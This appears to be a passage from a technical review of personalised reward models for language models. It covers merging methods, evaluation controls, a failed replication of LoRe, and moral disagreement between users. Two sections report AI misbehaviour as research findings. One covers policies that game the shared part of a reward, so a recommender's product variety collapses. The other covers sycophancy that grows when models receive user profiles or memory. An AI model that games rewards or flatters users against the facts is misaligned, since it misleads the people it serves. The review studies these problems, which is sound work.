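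With two specialised models, one for brevity and one for formality, and every brevity weight w from 0 to 1 equally likely at first, the average weight is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.29. The user then picks a short, casual reply over a long, formal one. If the probability of that choice is σ(4w − 2), the average rises to 0.64 and the standard deviation falls to 0.25. After five such choices, they are 0.83 and 0.13. Maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that best explain the choices, would put all the weight on brevity after the first choice.

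Shen and colleagues tested the method on radiology summaries, image captions and stories, with 29, 21 and 16 specialised models respectively. Language models simulated users with different tastes, made the comparisons and judged the final outputs. The table shows how often they preferred the output of Bayesian Pairwise Merging to each alternative after 100 comparisons, excluding ties.

| Alternative | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
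|---|---|---|---|
| Merge with equal coefficients | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| Best of eight replies from the equal merge | 82.5% | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| Merge with maximum-likelihood coefficients | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Separate policy trained on the user's comparisons | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

The coefficients carry useful information. In six pairs of simulated users who judged the same outputs, each user preferred those from the model fitted to their own choices. But maximum likelihood gave better outputs than the Bayesian average on all three tasks. The Bayesian average is probably too cautious, because it stays close to equal weights when there are many specialised models and few comparisons. Its coefficients did vary less than the maximum-likelihood ones across different samples of the same user's comparisons.

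In simulations where users followed the method's own assumptions, its 90% intervals for a user's weights contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Those are good results, but intervals based on the starting distribution alone did about as well and were about as wide, so the first 25 answers had hardly narrowed the range. The intervals also don't show whether the merged model will behave as the weights suggest, because averaging models' parameters doesn't guarantee an average of their behaviours.

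One of the researchers did the only human check, judging outputs as if they had each of two different tastes. The simulated users' feedback was also more consistent than real people's would be, because the researchers kept only choices that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two outputs.

### Training a policy

The last row of the table compares merging with separate policies, which the researchers trained directly on each simulated user's comparisons. The separate policies won on all three tasks after 100 comparisons. After 500, merging won 57.6% of the time on radiology summaries and 49.0% on stories, but still only 16.0% on image captions.

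Developers who train a policy do the optimisation once, so each later reply needs only one generation. But they have to repeat the training for every user, and again when a user's tastes change. They can share the computation among users by training one policy per group, as PREC does for robots.

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that guided generation is the only practical choice, because training for each user costs too much at scale and best of N is too slow. This is overstated, since merging avoids both problems. But many services will face those constraints, and the paper's tests of guided generation raise a more general question about held-out accuracy.

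### When accuracy doesn't lead to better replies

Most of the studies described so far judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy. Rezk and colleagues checked whether more accurate reward models also produce better replies. They compared several personalised methods with an average reward model at three stages:

1. Reward-model accuracy is the usual held-out accuracy.
2. Policy accuracy is the share of comparisons for which the combined score in guided generation, log-probability plus reward, is higher for the reply the user chose.
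3. Similarity to the user's own text shows whether the generated replies resemble what the user would have written.

On Reddit TL;DR, the accuracy of a method's reward model was a poor predictor of its policy accuracy. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Tau is 1 if two measures rank the methods in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If there are no ties, these values mean that the more accurate of two reward models also had the higher policy accuracy in only 54% to 66% of pairs. Policy accuracy was generally poor, but LoRe's was 81%, compared with 62% to 65% for the language model without any reward.

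On PRISM, the average reward model was the most accurate, at 77.9%, and the personalised ones ranged from 52.8% to 74.3%. VPL was only 68.4% accurate, but its policy accuracy was about as high as the average model's. The researchers also report that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce the method's claimed advantage over an average reward model, which fits Cai and colleagues' finding.

For the third stage they built Pref-LaMP, in which the task is to write a title for a researcher's abstract. The preferred reply is the researcher's real title, and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper by someone else. The table gives the word overlap between generated and real titles (ROUGE-1, out of 100) for the smallest and largest language models. The last column compares the largest model's guided titles with its unguided ones, using each method's own reward model.

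| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Overlap, 0.5B | Overlap, 7B | Win rate by its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | 40.3 | 45.5 | – |
| Average reward model | 85.0% | 41.4 | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| PReF | 51.5% | 40.9 | 45.8 | 55.5% |
| GenARM (unpersonalised, designed for word-by-word guidance) | 83.9% | 40.8 | 45.2 | 99.8% |
| Random examples of the user's titles in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 47.4 | – |
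| Relevant examples of the user's titles in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 48.9 | – |

The average reward model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but the two led to equally good titles. GenARM's reward model almost always scored GenARM's titles above unguided ones, although the unguided titles were slightly closer to the real ones. A developer relying on that win rate would have wrongly concluded that the method worked perfectly.

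Putting relevant examples in the prompt worked better than any reward with the largest model, but slightly worse than no personalisation with the smallest. This fits the earlier evidence that small language models make poor use of a user's history.

The results are strong evidence against guided generation but weaker evidence against reward models in general. The rejected title in Pref-LaMP belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often reject it simply because it doesn't fit the abstract. An accuracy of 85% is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a user's taste. Several methods also produced nearly identical overlap, only half a point above the unguided model, which suggests that the rewards barely affected the generated text.

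Best of N should narrow the gap, because the reward model then scores complete replies, as it did in training. Some gap remains, since candidates from one model differ less from each other than the replies in most comparison datasets do. Ma and colleagues' results suggest remedying this by training the reward model on candidates from the language model it will be used with.

### Exploiting the part of the reward that everyone shares

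A reward that works well for ranking can still fail when used to train a policy. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied language models that recommend products in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. A collaborative filtering model scored each recommendation using the customer's history, and the language model was trained to produce recommendations with high scores.

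On a dataset of beauty products with 15,750 test customers, the language model ranked 1,317 different products first for at least one customer before training, but only 837 afterwards. A check of accuracy alone would have missed this loss of variety, because the share of customers whose next product appeared among the top ten recommendations hardly changed (8.5% before and 8.4% after). When the collaborative filtering model ranked the products itself, it put 3,407 different ones first, so the loss didn't come from that model failing to distinguish between customers.

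To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

r(u,i) = m(i) + ε(u,i)

Here m(i) is product i's average score across customers, and ε(u,i) is how far customer u's score differs from that average. Training on m(i) alone left only 32 different products in first place, compared with 1,830 when training on ε(u,i) alone. The language model had evidently learned to recommend products with high average scores, which was an easy way to earn reward from almost any customer.

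One correction subtracts the average before training. The other also divides by how much each product's score varies between customers, which raised the number to 1,915. On a second dataset, of sports products, ordinary training cut the number from 840 to 169, while the first correction brought it to 699 and the second to 1,652. Compared with the uncorrected reward, accuracy was slightly lower on beauty products and slightly higher on sports products. A tenfold increase in the penalty for moving away from the original model, the role β plays in the formula above, made almost no difference over the 400 training steps.

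The same thing could happen to an assistant. If nearly every user gives friendly, well-organised replies a high reward, a policy can earn most of its reward by writing such replies for everyone. But the shared part of the reward also includes qualities that developers want to keep, such as correctness, so removing all of it would be a mistake.

Suppose a correct but plain reply has an average reward of 3.0 and a reward of 3.1 from this user, while a livelier but less reliable reply has 1.0 and 2.0. On the user's full rewards, the correct reply scores 1.1 higher. If developers subtract the averages, only the personal parts remain, and the less reliable reply scores higher, at 1.0 against 0.1. If they subtract half of each average, the correct reply scores slightly higher, at 1.6 against 1.5. Li and colleagues tested different proportions on products and found that recommendations became steadily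 more varied as they subtracted more of the average. For an assistant, an average reward model could estimate the shared part of each new reply's reward.

### Profiles, memory and flattery

A policy can also exploit the personal part of the reward. If a user tends to choose replies that agree with them, a reward model fitted to those choices will reward agreement, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

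*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in people's comparisons as how often the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate because the user was right. But when users made a moral or interpersonal claim that the researchers' grading system classed as invalid, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much flattery a reward model learns therefore depends heavily on who gives the feedback and what the researchers ask them to do.

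The more direct experiments put information about the user in the prompt. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five language models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, all from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. A language model judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

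Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile that a language model had extracted from that history. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
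| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the models to personalise their replies, and Jain and colleagues suggest this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the student. GPT 5.1's results show that a profile does not always make an assistant more flattering.

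The students also rated explanations of political topics. Explanations written with their chat history matched their views more closely, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly inferred their politics. Knowing the user better therefore made this form of sycophancy worse.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger and more controlled test on 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages from simulated users, each containing a doubtful claim, and measured how often the models failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the simulated user directly before the message raised this rate by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on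 the profile matching the message.

When 32,000 tokens (word pieces) of unrelated science and coding questions separated the profile from the message, the increase over no context fell to 2.4 points. Inserting that much text is too clumsy to be a remedy, but the result shows that the profile's placement matters. Because the users were simulated and the messages were deliberately provocative, these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often people encounter the problem.

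*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,600 tasks for cases where an assistant saves a user's claim to its memory and relies on it in later conversations. If the claim is wrong, it can keep causing errors for as long as it stays in memory.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) may help explain why profiles do more harm than full histories. In conversations where a user expresses a misconception, it finds more sycophancy when models use a memory system than when they read the earlier chat. Much of the increase comes from the step that extracts notes. A note such as "believes that cracking knuckles causes arthritis" preserves the user's claim but can leave out the assistant's correction. The paper tests two remedies on one memory system: including the assistant's side of the conversation, and summarising the history. Both reduced sycophancy without lowering performance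 on other benchmarks.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest withholding the profile when a question calls for factual correction, but they did not test this. The assistant would have to recognise such questions, and withholding the profile too often would remove useful personalisation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) covers both kinds of mistake by testing whether assistants ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it when appropriate.

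These experiments changed the prompt rather than optimising replies against a personal reward model, so the size of the effect under such optimisation is unknown. With component reward models, protecting the weight on factual accuracy, as suggested earlier, would help here too. A user who prefers gentle replies could then still get a gentle correction.

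## Testing whether the personal part adds anything

A personalised assistant can beat an ordinary one without learning anything about its users. It may have trained on more data, or its extra parameters may have captured preferences that nearly everyone shares. In the interface test described earlier, for example, participants' own answers raised accuracy only from 61.12% to 62.05%. To measure what the personal part contributes, developers have to change that part and keep everything else the same.

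### Controls for the user's own weights

Suppose a system has a few component reward models and fitted weights for each user. Developers can score the same held-out comparisons with the user's own weights and with each of the alternatives below.

| Alternative | What it means if the user's own weights do better |
|---|---|
| Average reward model | The personalised system is more accurate than one model for everyone |
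| Equal weights on all components | Some components deserve more weight, though perhaps the same ones for every user |
| Weights of another user, drawn at random | The weights fit this user better than they fit a stranger |
| Weights learned after shuffling identities | The gain depends on knowing who made each comparison |

For the last control, developers randomly reassign the rater identifiers before training and repeat the whole procedure. Each "user" is now a random mixture of people, so there are no individual tastes to learn. If the system still beats the average reward model by as much as before, the gain came from something other than personalisation, such as the extra parameters. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how large a gain can arise by chance.

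This test needs more than one control. Suppose a user's own weights are 66% accurate, a stranger's weights are 60% accurate, and the average reward model is also 66% accurate. The user's weights do contain personal information, but the user would do just as well with the average model.

Slanina's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, shows how equal weights can mislead as a control. Slanina built a profile for each PRISM participant from the toxicity of the replies they had rated badly. Each profile has six numbers for kinds of toxicity such as insults and threats. A language model wrote eight replies to each of 200 PRISM prompts, and the system chose the reply that best fitted the prompt author's profile. Slanina repeated this four times with different random seeds.

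The error is the average difference in toxicity scores between the chosen reply and the reply the participant preferred in PRISM. The table gives it in thousandths for two ways of measuring fit, a weighted distance and the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between the six scores.

| Profile used to choose the reply | Weighted distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 14.3 | 15.2 |
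| Random other participants' | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| Average of all participants | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| Equal weights on the six kinds of toxicity | 15.8 | 19.0 |
| None (a random choice from the eight replies) | 18.9 | 18.9 |

Equal weights were significantly worse with both measures, but replacing the participant's own profile with a stranger's made no significant difference (p = 0.42 and 0.59). Unequal weights helped regardless of whose profile they came from, so their advantage over equal weights is not evidence of personalisation.

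Slanina argues that average error is too coarse to detect the personal effect, and proposes counting how often the chosen reply is more toxic than the one the participant preferred. The count covers only the kinds of toxicity to which the participant is more sensitive than most, according to their profile. With the weighted distance, the chosen reply was more toxic 41.2% of the time with the participant's own profile, 44.5% with a stranger's (p = 0.0003) and 42.8% with the average profile.

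This shows that the profile changed which replies the system chose, but it is weaker evidence that participants would have preferred those replies. The measure counts only replies that are too toxic, and it uses the same dimensions on which the profile makes the system choose less toxic replies. A reply that is blander than the participant wanted does not count as an error. The effect was also not significant with the Mahalanobis distance (p = 0.07), and it disappeared when language models chose the replies.

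### New users, planted preferences and the worst-served users

The main test should use people whose comparisons were not used to train the shared components. PReF's 13-point drop between known and new users, described earlier, shows how much testing on known users can overstate performance. Developers should also use a separate group of users to choose settings such as the number of components, so that they don't tune the system to the test.

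Comparisons from the same choice have to go into the same set, either training or test. If two of the three comparisons from one Community Alignment choice go into training and the third into the test, a model can get the third right by recognising the winning reply it saw in training. Eldagla and colleagues therefore divided their data by conversation turn, not by comparison.

If the personal weights add nothing, either the users have similar tastes or the method can't detect how they differ. To help tell which, developers can edit the data so that half the users like some quality and the other half dislike it, then check whether the method finds the two groups. They should repeat the test with progressively weaker preferences. The weakest preference the method can find shows how large a real difference it could have missed.

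Average accuracy can also hide harm to some users. If personalisation raises accuracy by 5 points for 60% of users and lowers it by 5 points for the rest, the average gain is 1 point. Developers should report how many users did worse than with the average reward model, and by how much. Some users may do worse only by chance, so developers can split each user's test comparisons in half, use one half to identify the worst-served users, and report those users' accuracy on the other half.

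### How many test pairs are needed

If a model predicts a share p of n independent test pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.62 and n = 2,400, the standard error is 0.99 percentage points. Many reported gains are no larger than this. The interface test had 2,400 pairs and a gain of 0.93 points, and Meta Reward Modeling beat its average reward model on PRISM by 0.7 points with the same embeddings. If developers test two models on separate sets of 2,400 pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is 1.4 points.

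Scoring both models on the same pairs removes much of this noise, because a difficult pair usually counts against both. Only pairs on which the models predict different choices affect the result, and on each of those exactly one model is right. Let b be the share of pairs that only the personalised model predicts correctly, and c the share that only the average reward model does. The gain is b − c, with a standard error of

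√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

If b is 5.5% and c is 4.5%, the models differ on 10% of pairs and the gain is 1 point. With 2,400 pairs, the standard error of the gain is 0.65 points. The table also gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point at the 5% significance level.

| Test | Standard error with 2,400 pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs for each model | 1.40 points | 37,000 for each model |
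| Same pairs, predictions differ on 20% | 0.91 points | 15,700 |
| Same pairs, predictions differ on 10% | 0.65 points | 7,800 |
| Same pairs, predictions differ on 4% | 0.41 points | 3,100 |

These figures are right only if the pairs are independent, and pairs from one person usually aren't. If personalisation suits someone, it tends to help on many of their pairs. With 120 pairs from each of 20 people, even a correlation of 0.01 between the gains on two pairs from the same person multiplies the variance by 1 + 119 × 0.01, or 2.19. The 2,400 pairs then give about as much information as 1,100 independent ones.

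Developers can repeatedly draw a random sample of users, with replacement, and recalculate the gain from personalisation each time. The spread of the results shows how much the gain depends on which users took part. Retraining the model with a different random seed doesn't measure this, because the users stay the same.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to separate what users share from what is personal. It splits each user's weights into two parts:

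r_u(x,y) = Σ_k (m_k + δ_uk) · φ_k(x,y)

As before, φ_k(x,y) is component k's score for the reply. The population term m_k is the same for everyone, and the personal term δ_uk is user u's deviation from it. Both can be positive or negative. The method fits the components and both sets of weights together, with separate penalties on the size of the shared and personal parts.

Setting every personal term to zero leaves a single reward model for everyone, and the change in accuracy shows what the personal terms contributed. For example, suppose the population weights on brevity and formality are (0.5, 0.5) and one user's personal terms are (−0.3, +0.2), which gives total weights of (0.2, 0.7). If the first of two replies scores 2 points higher on brevity and 1 point lower on formality, its predicted chance of being preferred is 62% under the population weights and 43% under the user's total weights,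 so the personal terms reverse the prediction.

The test on Community Alignment used 200 people and frozen embeddings from an existing reward model, which was 64.0% accurate without further training. Reward Basis Decomposition was 3.0 points more accurate. Removing the personal terms raised accuracy by 0.07 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.19 points between runs. The whole improvement therefore came from learning what the users had in common.

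Removing the penalty on the personal terms did not change the result, so the penalty was not suppressing a useful signal. The researchers also found no gain among the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another user chosen at random.

To test the method on new users, the researchers trained on 140 people, then froze all the shared parts of the model and fitted only personal terms for the other 60. The table shows average accuracy over three runs. The original reward model reached 63.8% on the same people.

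| Comparisons from each new user | Population weights only | With personal terms | Change in points (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

After five answers, the personal terms made predictions worse on average, probably because they fitted noise. But the loss was no larger than the variation between runs, so the results are better evidence of no gain than of real harm.

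The experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few tenths of a point, though it should have detected a gain of a full point. It had 9,010 held-out pairs for the 200 Community Alignment users. If the personal terms changed 4% of predictions, the standard error would be about 0.2 points even if the pairs were independent.

### What the planted preferences show

The researchers also created 60 simulated users with known tastes, who all judged replies from the same pool. On 37% of the distinct pairs, some of these users preferred one reply and some preferred the other. In one run, the accuracies were:

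| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original reward model | 48.0% |
| One set of weights for everyone | 52.2% |
| Another user's | 57.7% |
| The user's own, as fitted | 91.1% |
| The user's true preferences | 100% |

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong and every user has made many comparisons (240 each in this simulation). Real PRISM participants made far fewer, so the researchers ran a second test with PRISM's embeddings and 15 comparisons per user. They chose a direction in the embedding space, then made half the users prefer replies further along it and the other half prefer replies less far along it. For a randomly chosen direction, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it.

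This rules out the simplest objection, that 15 comparisons are too few to learn anything about anyone. However, the planted preference was very strong. Even at the weakest non-zero setting reported, the replies differed along the chosen direction by half the typical distance between two replies' embeddings. If that distance were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the typical difference in any one direction would be 1/64 of it, so the planted difference was about 32 times as large. A real liking for slightly warmer replies could be far harder to detect.

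### The attempt to replicate LoRe

By contrast, Bose and colleagues had reported that LoRe beat an average reward model by ten points on new PRISM users. LoRe's accuracy was 71.0%, although each new user supplied fewer than four comparisons on average.

Eldagla and colleagues ran the code released by LoRe's developers and found a fault in how it prepared the text. The code stored the chosen reply as plain text but the rejected reply as a list, and converting the list to text left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected reply. A model could therefore identify the rejected reply by its punctuation, in both the training and test data. With this fault, accuracy was about 98%. After the researchers formatted both replies the same way, it fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model.

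Eldagla and colleagues also corrected a second error, which had made the code use the wrong part of the original model as the reference point for training. The published figures were higher than theirs, and they say LoRe's developers told them privately that the faulty text preparation explains the difference.

That explanation is second-hand and doesn't account for everything. The published figure was 71%, not 98%. An average reward model trained on the same faulty text should also have learned to detect the brackets, yet the published one gained no such advantage. The released code may differ from the code that produced the published results. Even so, two other groups also failed to reproduce LoRe's lead over an average model, as described earlier, so the 71% is not good evidence for personalisation.

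Shuffling user identities would have exposed the fault in the released code. The brackets mark the rejected reply no matter who made the choice, so accuracy would have stayed near 98%.

### Why results on the same data differ

A weak average reward model explains some of the positive results. In Bose and colleagues' test on Reddit TL;DR, LoRe led the average model by 6.2 points for new users (66.2% against 60.0%) when each of the 20 training users supplied 100 comparisons. With 150 from each, the lead shrank to 2.4 points (66.7% against 64.3%), so much of the original lead came from training the average model on too little data. Cai and colleagues' average model later reached 67.8% with 100 comparisons per training user, more than LoRe had achieved with 150.

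An average reward model from another dataset is also a poor baseline. In Eldagla and colleagues' test on one split of Community Alignment, population weights learned from that dataset scored 70.5%, the original reward model scored 63.6%, and population weights learned from PRISM scored 59.8%. A personalised model trained on Community Alignment could easily beat the last two without learning anything about individuals. The average model should always train on the same comparisons as the personalised one.

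Researchers find little benefit from personalisation on PRISM, perhaps because it has too few comparisons per person. That doesn't explain why they also find little on Community Alignment, where even people with more than 200 comparisons gained nothing.

The objection to using linear weights on frozen embeddings is harder to dismiss. If the embeddings don't record whether a reply is funny, no set of weights can favour funny replies. Fixed weights also can't easily represent someone who likes jokes in casual conversation but not in medical advice. The planted preferences don't test for either problem, because they lie along directions that a linear model can represent.

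*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation by training whole language models instead of weights on frozen embeddings. One model learned from everyone's PRISM comparisons. Another learned from the same data but also had a small set of parameters for each participant. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and talked to these two models, the language model both had started from, and a version whose prompt described the participant. They did not know which model was which.

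| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with the original model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal parameters | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's comparisons together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Original model with a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from pooled training. The personal parameters added a statistically significant 1.46 points, but the difference in first choices was not quite significant (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). After the full conversations, participants were not significantly more likely to rank the personalised model first (p = 0.31).

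This is better evidence than held-out accuracy, because the participants judged replies made for them. But no one talked to a model with another participant's parameters, so the 1.46 points may partly reflect differences in how the two models were trained. Using comparisons that were two years old may also understate the benefit, although 92% of participants agreed that their original statement of what they wanted from an AI still applied.

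Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. On average, the simulated rankings closely matched the real ones. But when GPT-4o read a participant's four conversations, it picked that participant's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It also ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, while the real participants preferred the personalised one. Simulated users can help developers reject a bad model, but they are a poor way to measure a small gain from personalisation.

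The remaining explanation is that the questions didn't divide people. This seems less likely for Community Alignment, because the researchers deliberately varied its replies, though people may still have disagreed mostly by chance. Many of its prompts went to several people, so developers could repeat the comparison between a user's own weights and a stranger's on the most divisive pairs. P-GenRM showed a gain on PRISM comparisons that earlier researchers had filtered for this purpose, which suggests that the choice of questions matters. But a gain on filtered pairs is little guide to how often users would notice it.

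Weak baselines are the best-supported explanation for the large published gains. The near-zero gains could still come from questions on which people mostly agree, embeddings that don't capture what users care about, or preferences that are real but weak.

### Benchmarks designed to isolate personal needs

*Personalized RewardBench* approaches the last problem by creating pairs of replies that differ in a known way. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with criteria for what the user wants from an answer. A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote one reply to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. Human raters scored how well the replies met the criteria on a five-point scale, giving 4.8 to 4.9 to those written to meet them and 1.4 to 1.5 to the others.

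The table compares three kinds of test. The two style classifiers used only features such as sentence length or the frequency of common words like "the". The table shows whichever of them did better in each subject area.

| | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style classifier | 65.0% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Best reward model, without information about the user | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
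| Gemini-3-Flash with the user's criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Gemini-3-Flash had the highest score without the criteria, 75.94%. That was more than 20 points below the last row, and the gap shows how much a model could gain from knowing what the user wanted. The result makes the benchmark look somewhat better than it is, because the same language model had written the replies to fit those criteria.

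A score in the low sixties is little evidence of personalisation, because style alone gives a score that high. The replies also differed slightly in general quality. Raters scored the preferred replies for helpfulness at about 4.9 and the others at 4.3 to 4.6, which gives an average reward model some information for predicting preferences.

The researchers also trained five kinds of reward model with and without a profile based on the user's history. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases. With a 3-billion-parameter model, results were mixed. For example, the profile lowered a standard reward model's accuracy on lifestyle questions from 71.2% to 68.6%. Each subject area has between 767 and 1,074 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, and many of the differences are no larger than that. The benchmark has only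 one question per user, so it is unsuitable for testing weights fitted to a person's own comparisons.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) took facts about real users from their past conversations and had five language models write replies with and without those facts. Three annotators compared the two versions and judged 54.6% of the personalised replies to be no better than the generic ones. Every language model used as a judge rated the personalised replies higher on average than the annotators did.

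Reward models trained on the annotators' ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. The annotators agreed only modestly with each other, with a correlation of 0.325. If every pair of annotators agrees equally well, a model that perfectly captured what their ratings have in common would have a correlation of about 0.57 with one annotator's ratings, or 0.77 with the average of all three. Disagreement between annotators therefore explains only part of the poor result.

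The annotators were also strangers to the users, and might judge a reference to a user's job differently from how the user would. The study measures whether personalised replies seem better to other people. This can help catch clumsy personalisation, but it can't show whether a reward model has learned one person's taste.

### Users with no close neighbours

Similarity weighting always produces a set of weights, even for someone who resembles nobody in the database. Suppose one user's three nearest neighbours have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another's have cosines of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the formula described earlier gives both sets of neighbours weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula depends only on the differences between the cosines, so the weights don't show that the second user's neighbours are much less similar to them.

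A simple remedy is to mix the neighbours' estimate with the average reward model:

r_u = λ · r_neighbours + (1 − λ) · r_average

Here λ is between 0 and 1 and should be higher when the matches are better. Suppose the neighbours' reward difference favours reply A over reply B by 1.0, and the average model favours B by 0.5. If λ is the highest cosine, the difference for the first user (λ = 0.9) is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.85. For the second user (λ = 0.2) it is 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.20, so that user gets reply B, which most people prefer.

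Component models often do something similar automatically. If none of the components measures what an unusual user cares about, the fitted weights can't predict that user's choices well, and a penalty on personal terms keeps the weights close to the population's. Falling back on the average reward model is safer than using a bad match, but these users gain nothing from personalisation. Slanina warns of a similar effect in the toxicity profiles. They depend on an automatic detector with a known racial bias, which pulls people with uncommon profiles towards the average and erases the differences that personalisation is supposed to capture.

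Developers can measure how much personalisation depends on similar earlier users by removing some of them. For each test user, they delete the 50 most similar, refit the weights and compare the result with the average reward model. Repeating this with 100 or 500 deletions shows how similar the remaining users must be for personalisation to help. Below that level of similarity, the system should use the average model.

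The same test works for component models if developers retrain the components after each deletion. They can also plant a preference in one user in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. A method may recover a preference that half the users share but miss the same preference when only one person has it, because that person's comparisons have almost no influence on the shared components.

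## Where similarity should not decide: moral and value disagreement

A user's close neighbours can still be poor predictors of that user's judgements. Suppose Dana and Eli have judged the same 24 pairs of replies. They agreed on 18 of the 20 pairs that differed in style, but on only 1 of the 4 that differed in moral outlook. Their overall agreement is 19 out of 24, or 79%, so Eli looks like a good neighbour for Dana. When Dana next asks a moral question, a system that relies on overall agreement will give Eli's judgement a large weight, even though the two mostly disagreed on the moral comparisons.

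Better measurement can fix that mistake, but it can't show whether an assistant ought to answer a moral question the way it expects the user would. That needs a separate argument, because an accurate prediction can still be a poor reason to act.

### Separate weights for each subject

The simplest correction is to measure similarity separately for each subject. The neighbour formula then becomes

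r_u(x,y) = Σ_v s_t(u,v) · r_v(x,y)

Here t is the subject of prompt x, and s_t(u,v) is the weight that earlier user v gets for user u on that subject. Eli can then get a high weight when Dana wants a cover letter and a low one when she asks about euthanasia. GroupLens did something similar in 1994 by keeping the ratings for each discussion group separate.

Measuring agreement on moral questions separately leaves less data. Two people who answered at random would agree on at most one of four questions 31% of the time, so four moral comparisons are weak evidence that Dana and Eli hold opposite values. They are better evidence that the pooled figure of 79% overstates the pair's moral agreement, because two people who agreed on 79% of moral questions would agree on at most one of four only about 3% of the time.

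Developers therefore need a default for pairs of users who share few moral comparisons. Adding five imaginary agreements and five imaginary disagreements, as in the earlier correction for small overlaps, puts Dana and Eli's moral similarity at 6/14, or 43%. If the ten imaginary comparisons instead match their agreement on style (nine agreements and one disagreement), the result is 10/14, or 71%, so the default affects the result more than the four real answers do. Developers could choose the default by asking a few hundred people standard questions about style and morals, then checking whether pairs who agree more on style also agree more on morals. If they don't, comparisons about style should not affect the weights for moral questions.

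Each extra subject also leaves fewer of the new user's own answers per subject. Thirty comparisons spread over six subjects leave five for each, and the standard error of a 70% agreement rate rises from 8 to 20 percentage points. A component model with six components would need 36 weights instead of six. Most users' feedback can probably support at most two or three broad subjects.

The ratings that Ali and colleagues collected give some indirect evidence that how similar two people are depends on the subject. Men and women differed significantly in how toxic they found the replies but not in how helpful. Age made a difference only for helpfulness, and political outlook only for sensitivity and emotional awareness. Two people of the same age and different politics might therefore agree about which replies are helpful but disagree about which are sensitive. However, each participant rated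 only five replies, and the analysis compares group averages, so it doesn't show whether two individuals who agree about one quality also agree about another.

### How stable moral choices are

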